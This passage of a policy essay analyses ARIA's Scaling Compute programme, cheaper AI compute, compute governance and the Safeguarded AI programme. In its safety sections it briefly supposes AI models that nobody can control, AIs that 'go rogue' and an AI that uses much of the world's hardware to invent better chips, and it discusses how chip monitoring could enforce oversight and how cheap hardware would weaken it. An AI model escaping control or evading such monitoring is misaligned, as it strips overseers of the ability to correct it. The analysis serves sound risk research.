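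The contracts may still be worthwhile. DSIT argues that private buyers will not go first, and that a public buyer can give a young company revenue and a chance to prove itself. UK researchers will also use the machines, so they can find out what works. But the supercomputer is not due until 2030 (Stan, 2026, *UK commits £1.3bn to AI hardware, skills, and justice reform*), well after Scaling Compute ends. A cloud company buying the chips with its own money, and then ordering more, would be better evidence of demand.

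### Rain AI and the promise of a big customer

Rain AI, an American start-up that won two of ARIA's twelve awards, once appeared to have that kind of customer. In 2019 OpenAI signed a letter of intent to spend $51 million on Rain's chips when they became available, DatacenterDynamics reported. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had personally invested more than $1 million in Rain.

OpenAI never completed the purchase. After its funding round collapsed, Rain looked for a buyer. It also sought a $3 million loan to keep going, AIM Research reported. Rain found no buyer and almost completely shut down, and OpenAI acquired its patents, according to Palazzolo in *OpenAI Acquired Patents from Altman-Backed AI Chip Startup Following Failed Acquisition*.

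Clifford told the Lords he would be comfortable if all but one of ARIA's early programmes missed their objectives. Still, Rain's collapse is a setback for Scaling Compute. It also shows that a promise to buy may be worth little when the seller has yet to produce a working chip. The British contracts are firmer than a letter of intent, but the companies still have to deliver.

Rain's ideas may outlive the company if OpenAI uses the patents. Clifford might not see that as a loss, since he argued that the public benefits from new technology mainly when people adopt it, whoever owns it. Lord Drayson, a member of the committee, was unconvinced and complained about investment flowing out of the UK.

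### What ARIA can be credited with

Fractile is ARIA's best commercial success so far. It raised £165 million in May 2026 and over £500 million in November, at a valuation above £5 billion, according to DSIT and the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). Its backers include the large private investors CapitalG and Lightspeed. This looks like the sequence Gur had in mind, a small public grant followed by much more private money.

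But OLIX also attracted large investments and a government contract, apparently without ARIA. Dina (2026), in *Dutch chipmaker Axelera reportedly in talks to raise another $400M*, reports that the Dutch chip company is in talks to raise $400 million nine months after a $250 million round. Investors can see Nvidia's profits and would probably have looked for competitors anyway. ARIA's original budget for all twelve projects was less than a tenth of Fractile's November round. ARIA's grant may have helped Fractile hire engineers or reassured the next investor, but there is no good public evidence of how much difference it made.

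Investors and the government committed hundreds of millions of pounds before anyone had shown a thousandfold improvement. This is encouraging for new chip companies, but it undermines Gur's reason for setting the target so high, because a much smaller expected gain was enough to attract funding, at least during an AI investment boom.

The case that the Lab has changed something is stronger. A single start-up has little reason to build a testbed that its competitors can use, and Nvidia has even less. The government has put in money alongside ARIA's, and DSIT wants the Sovereign AI fund to work with the Lab on testing technologies before they go into public computing facilities. ARIA may also have influenced policy less visibly. Clifford told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that he was also chairing the AI opportunities plan, which DSIT's hardware plan builds on. But his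 personal influence would not show that the programme's research had changed anyone's mind.

ARIA probably made the most difference to research that investors had the least reason to fund, such as Cornell's work on training with imprecise hardware or the simulators for unconventional machines. These projects are also the furthest from affecting the market. If they succeed, they could matter more than another inference chip, but finding out may take many years and funding from other sources.

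## Would cheaper computing make AI more dangerous, and does funding safety research alongside it help?

ARIA itself raised this question before Scaling Compute launched. In ARIA's *Scaling compute in the age of AI + taking inspiration from nature* (2023), an interviewer asked Bramhavar whether his programme conflicted with one being developed by fellow programme director David Dalrymple, known as davidad. Dalrymple worried about the risks of giving AI more computing power. Bramhavar replied that Dalrymple wanted to use mathematics to certify that AI systems were safe in critical applications, and that they both believed in AI's potential. If both programmes succeeded, he said, future AI could be "both safe and transformative".

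He did not say what would happen if only his own programme succeeded, or if it succeeded first. He also said that AI had become more impressive as computing power increased, and that nobody knew what it could do next. People who worry about cheaper compute would agree with both statements.

Very little other criticism of Scaling Compute on safety grounds seems to have been published. When Lord Berkeley asked ARIA's leaders about controversial research at the 2024 Lords hearing, Clifford named the programme on cooling the climate as the most obviously controversial. Neither he nor Gur mentioned Scaling Compute in reply, according to the UK Parliament transcript. The case against Scaling Compute therefore has to be built from arguments about cheaper compute in general, which were not written about ARIA.

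### Who gains from cheaper compute

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) distinguishes two effects of getting more AI for the same money. The access effect is that more people can afford to reach a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that everyone can reach a higher level on the same budget.

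In a longer version from 2023, Pilz and colleagues write a model's performance, p, as a function of the money invested in training it, i:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h is the number of operations the money buys, which depends on hardware, and f_a is the performance those operations produce, which depends on algorithms. Scaling Compute aimed to multiply f_h(i) by a thousand.

ARIA (2024) put the cost of training the largest models at over £100 million. If all of that cost were hardware, and hardware became a thousand times cheaper, a university or a criminal group with £100,000 could afford the same training run. But a company that still had £100 million could use a thousand times as much compute as before. It would still have a thousand times as much compute as the university, and both would be training much more capable models.

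The university would also need skilled engineers and good data, and a thousand times the compute doesn't make a model a thousand times better. But it is still a big change, equal to between four and five years of growth in training compute at the rate so far.

Pilz and colleagues expect the companies that spend most on compute to discover new capabilities first, including most of the dangerous ones. There are exceptions. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, needed about a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute, and similar tools might help someone design a biological weapon. In general, though, dangerous capabilities would appear at a few large companies and then spread as costs fell. Governments could use the time in between to prepare defences or to restrict what an attacker would need, such as laboratory equipment, but they would have less time if costs fell suddenly.

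The leading companies could use their better models to protect everyone else, for instance by detecting cyberattacks. This works only where defence can keep up with attack. Even an excellent protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker model. And if the danger is a model that nobody can control, a careful company that decides not to deploy it protects people only temporarily, because cheaper compute will eventually let someone else build it.

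This analysis is about the cost of training, whereas ARIA has moved towards inference. Cheaper inference would not let a small group train a leading model. But anyone who already had a model, perhaps because its developer had published the parameters, could run a thousand times as many copies for the same money. That would help both attackers looking for software flaws and defenders trying to fix them.

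### Keeping watch on chips

Compute governance means overseeing AI development by monitoring or controlling access to chips and data centres. Supporters favour it because large data centres are hard to hide and very few companies can make the most advanced chips. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the machines that print the finest circuits. The United States has used this near-monopoly to restrict China's access to the machines.

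If Scaling Compute worked, it would weaken both advantages. One benefit ARIA hopes for is less dependence on leading-edge chip manufacturing. That would help a country worried about its own chip supply, but a government trying to control who gets chips would have more factories to watch. And if the hardware for a £100 million training run cost £100,000, it might fit in an ordinary server room. Pilz and colleagues think monitoring the largest clusters would still be worthwhile, because the most capable models would come from them. But monitoring only those clusters would miss many of the people who could train a model as good as today's.

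Some unconventional hardware could be much harder to monitor than anything ARIA is funding. In a post from about the end of 2022, Rager and Webster discussed brain-inspired networks of tiny wires that assemble themselves when someone puts a drop of liquid on a surface. They worried that hobbyists might one day buy kits for making them. That worry doesn't fit ARIA's projects well, because ARIA prefers standard chipmaking, and a chip factory is much easier to find than a hobbyist's workbench.

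The Scaling Inference Lab's first experiment, with cheap or older GPUs, could affect compute governance sooner than the new chips do. If it succeeds, restrictions on the newest chips will be less effective, because buyers can use older ones instead.

Dalrymple now thinks the world can't rely on the bottleneck in chipmaking anyway. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a podcast interview from mid-2026, he said a reported Chinese effort to end the country's dependence on ASML had made an international agreement to slow AI unworkable, whether or not the effort succeeds. He was not talking about Scaling Compute, but if he is right, ARIA would do less harm by weakening the chipmaking bottleneck, because it is already failing as a form of control.

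### Do the replies hold up?

The cost of AI computing is falling without ARIA's help. In the 2023 version of their paper, Pilz and colleagues reported that the performance per dollar of AI chips had doubled about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the compute needed for language models every 10 to 25 months. Together, these trends would make a given level of performance a thousand times cheaper in roughly six to ten years.

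ARIA could therefore bring forward the spread of dangerous capabilities, but it would not be the only cause. If its hardware met the original target in 2034, it might still be about 19 times better value than commercial chips. On the trends in the 2023 paper, improvements in chips and algorithms would together deliver another 19-fold saving within two and a half to four years anyway. Bringing the saving forward by that long is a modest acceleration, though many ARIA programmes last about as long. This argument is only a partial defence of ARIA, because if Gur was right that the thousandfold gain was unlikely without the programme, any extra risk from that gain was also unlikely without it.

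Cheaper compute would also help AI safety researchers. Few academics or public bodies can afford to train anything like a leading model, and some safety methods work better with more compute. *The Sweet Lesson* lists several, including a proposal by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, for an AI whose estimates of catastrophic risk become more reliable the longer it computes. But the performance effect limits these benefits. A university that could train a model of today's standard would learn a lot about today's models, but companies would have moved on to models trained with a thousand times the compute. Safety researchers would narrow that gap only if cheaper compute helped them more than it helped everyone else.

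Some people argue that rapid progress is safer because it avoids a hardware overhang, a stock of available compute that would let AI capability jump once someone found a better method. On this view, if the best models always need most of the world's chips, no single discovery can suddenly produce thousands of very fast AIs, and society has time to adapt. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI using much of the world's hardware might invent better algorithms and chips, and that the chips used to train a model can then run many copies of it. They add that Sam Altman used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving fast, then rushed to build far more hardware.

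Even if the argument were sound, it would support using existing chips fully, not making new ones a thousand times cheaper. A sudden fall in price could cause the kind of jump its proponents warn about.

One version of the argument suits ARIA better. If far more efficient hardware is possible, it may be safer for people to develop it gradually now than for a powerful AI to discover it later. Yudkowsky and Soares provide part of this case by comparing a data centre that uses as much electricity as a small city with a human who needs about as much as a large light bulb. Bramhavar's thesis starts from the same gap between machines and nature. But the argument depends on the hardware arriving while AI is still fairly weak, and ARIA hopes for large effects only over about a decade.

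Finally, the programme probably adds very little risk, because £100 million is tiny compared with what companies spend, but this shrinks its expected benefits too. If the programme has a 1% chance of changing the price of compute, the expected harm and the expected good from cheaper compute are both a hundredth of what they would be if success were certain. The programme's size therefore doesn't affect which is larger. The only exceptions are benefits that don't depend on cheaper compute, such as training British chip engineers. Bramhavar clearly thinks the subject is important, having written in 2025 that technologies that increase the supply of compute would have major economic, geopolitical and societal implications.

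### Why the order matters

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term differential technological development in 2002. It means trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. Bostrom doubted that anyone could permanently stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential. He thought people could still affect how fast technologies developed, and perhaps in what order, so that defences were in place before the means of attack had spread.

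On this view, Bramhavar's answer in 2023 was incomplete. Suppose that, without ARIA, a protective tool would be ready in 2036, and hardware cheap enough to make it necessary would arrive in 2038. If ARIA funds both and brings the tool forward by one year and the hardware by four, the hardware arrives in 2034 and the tool in 2035. Both programmes have succeeded, but the tool now arrives a year after the hardware instead of two years before it.

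It isn't always obvious which technologies are protective. Nielsen points out that a shield against nuclear missiles looks defensive, but might make its owner more willing to strike first. Bostrom's own 2002 list of risk-reducing technologies would have included Scaling Compute, since it covered information technology and even superintelligence, which he thought could help with the dangers of nanotechnology. Nielsen recommends that independent people with varied views keep re-evaluating such judgements.

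ARIA's structure makes it hard to plan the order of two programmes. Each director runs their own programme, and Clifford told the Lords that the board does not directly intervene in programme decisions. The board has an ethics subcommittee to oversee controversial work, but that is a different job from checking whether one programme is getting ahead of another.

Markets may also shift the balance of funding away from safety. Nielsen argues that they handle safety well when customers bear the danger directly, as airline passengers do, and badly when the harm falls on other people or takes a long time to appear. Public money for a promising AI chip may therefore attract more private money than the same amount spent on preventing disasters. Fractile's November funding round was more than eight times the budget of ARIA's main AI safety programme.

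### What happened to Safeguarded AI

That programme is Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple launched in 2024. Its budget is £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, so ARIA is spending about £1.70 on Scaling Compute for every £1 on Safeguarded AI. Both programmes are due to end in late 2027.

Dalrymple planned to use AI without having to prove that the AI itself was safe. He compared powerful AI to uranium, which is dangerous but useful inside the right container. Experts would write a mathematical model of, say, a power grid, and specify what must never happen to it. An AI would then design a controller and prove that it met the specification, which can be extremely hard. A small, trusted program would check the proof, a much easier task, before anyone used the controller.

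He hoped that governments would eventually agree to require this approach or an equivalent. In the podcast, he said his work up to 2025 had assumed that everyone with enough compute to be dangerous would follow it. The two programmes conflicted here because cheaper compute would have increased the number of people who had to agree. This conflict follows from the plan as he described it, although he was not discussing Scaling Compute at the time.

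Commercial AI then advanced faster than Dalrymple had expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he said he had cancelled the main competition for machine-learning research because he expected ordinary commercial models to gain many of the necessary abilities soon, and thought he would probably not have chosen any of the applicants. ARIA later also cancelled a planned funding round for physical systems, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, replaced him as director.

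In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann says that ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She also thinks timely international agreement on Dalrymple's original approach is less likely, so the programme now tries to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA has since given £22 million to eight projects that will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

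Neither programme has yet produced what it promised. Scaling Compute has a working chip from Normal Computing but has not demonstrated a thousandfold saving. Safeguarded AI has mostly funded theory, and Dalrymple expects useful tools at the end of 2027. In 2022, when he first described the idea, he expected it to take five to ten years. He now says it would already have to be ready to prevent anyone from deploying an extremely dangerous superintelligence. So the safety work has fallen behind commercial AI, even though ARIA's new chips have not sped up commercial AI.

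Faster AI has helped the programme in one way, because it can now do much of the proof-writing. Cheaper inference from Scaling Compute would let it attempt more proofs. But Ammann warns in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that a proof is only as strong as the specification and assumptions behind it, and getting these right for a real system is still hard. People have to check that work carefully, and cheaper chips don't give them more time to do it. An attacker who needs to find only one flaw could benefit from cheap inference immediately.

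Dalrymple now puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at under 5%, down from somewhere in the seventies in 2022, according to the podcast's introduction, which an AI model wrote. An argument against Scaling Compute that cites his old concerns is incomplete without this change. But his main reason is that recent models seem to him to be getting wiser, and he admits that he can't pass this evidence on to others. He also still expects some AIs to go rogue. His change of view doesn't show that cheaper compute is safe, or that funding Safeguarded AI made it safe.

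### Hardware that makes oversight easier

ARIA could also pursue safety through hardware. One idea, which researchers developed in 2025, is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Each AI chip would come with a small secure processor in a tamper-resistant casing. The processor would monitor how the chip was used and could enforce agreed rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run. The chip's owner could prove to an outsider that they had followed the rules without revealing the model or its data. The guarantees are flexible because people could update the rules after installing the chips.

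A programme based on this idea might pay for tamper-resistant casings, secure processors that outsiders can inspect, and teams that try to break them. Safeguarded AI could contribute, because Ammann's thesis lists checking processor designs and firmware (the software built into hardware) among its possible applications. In her profile for MATS, a research training programme, she describes her work as ranging from secure silicon to software. The Scaling Inference Lab could test the results in working racks. New kinds of chip are a good place to start because their designers can include the secure processor from the beginning.

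These guarantees would not solve the problem on their own. They do nothing about the chips people already own, and buyers might prefer a rival's unrestricted chip, particularly if it were cheaper. They would also give power to whoever sets the rules. Nielsen notes that Bostrom counted surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, while many others see it as a tool of tyranny. Those critics could object to a chip that monitors its owner for the same reason.

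The guarantees would do the most good if they became standard before cheap, unrestricted alternatives were widely available. A differential hardware programme would therefore spend some of its money on secure chips before trying to make compute a thousand times cheaper, or would require such protections in the projects it funds. ARIA's published targets for Scaling Compute are about cost, so a team could meet them with a chip that made oversight harder.
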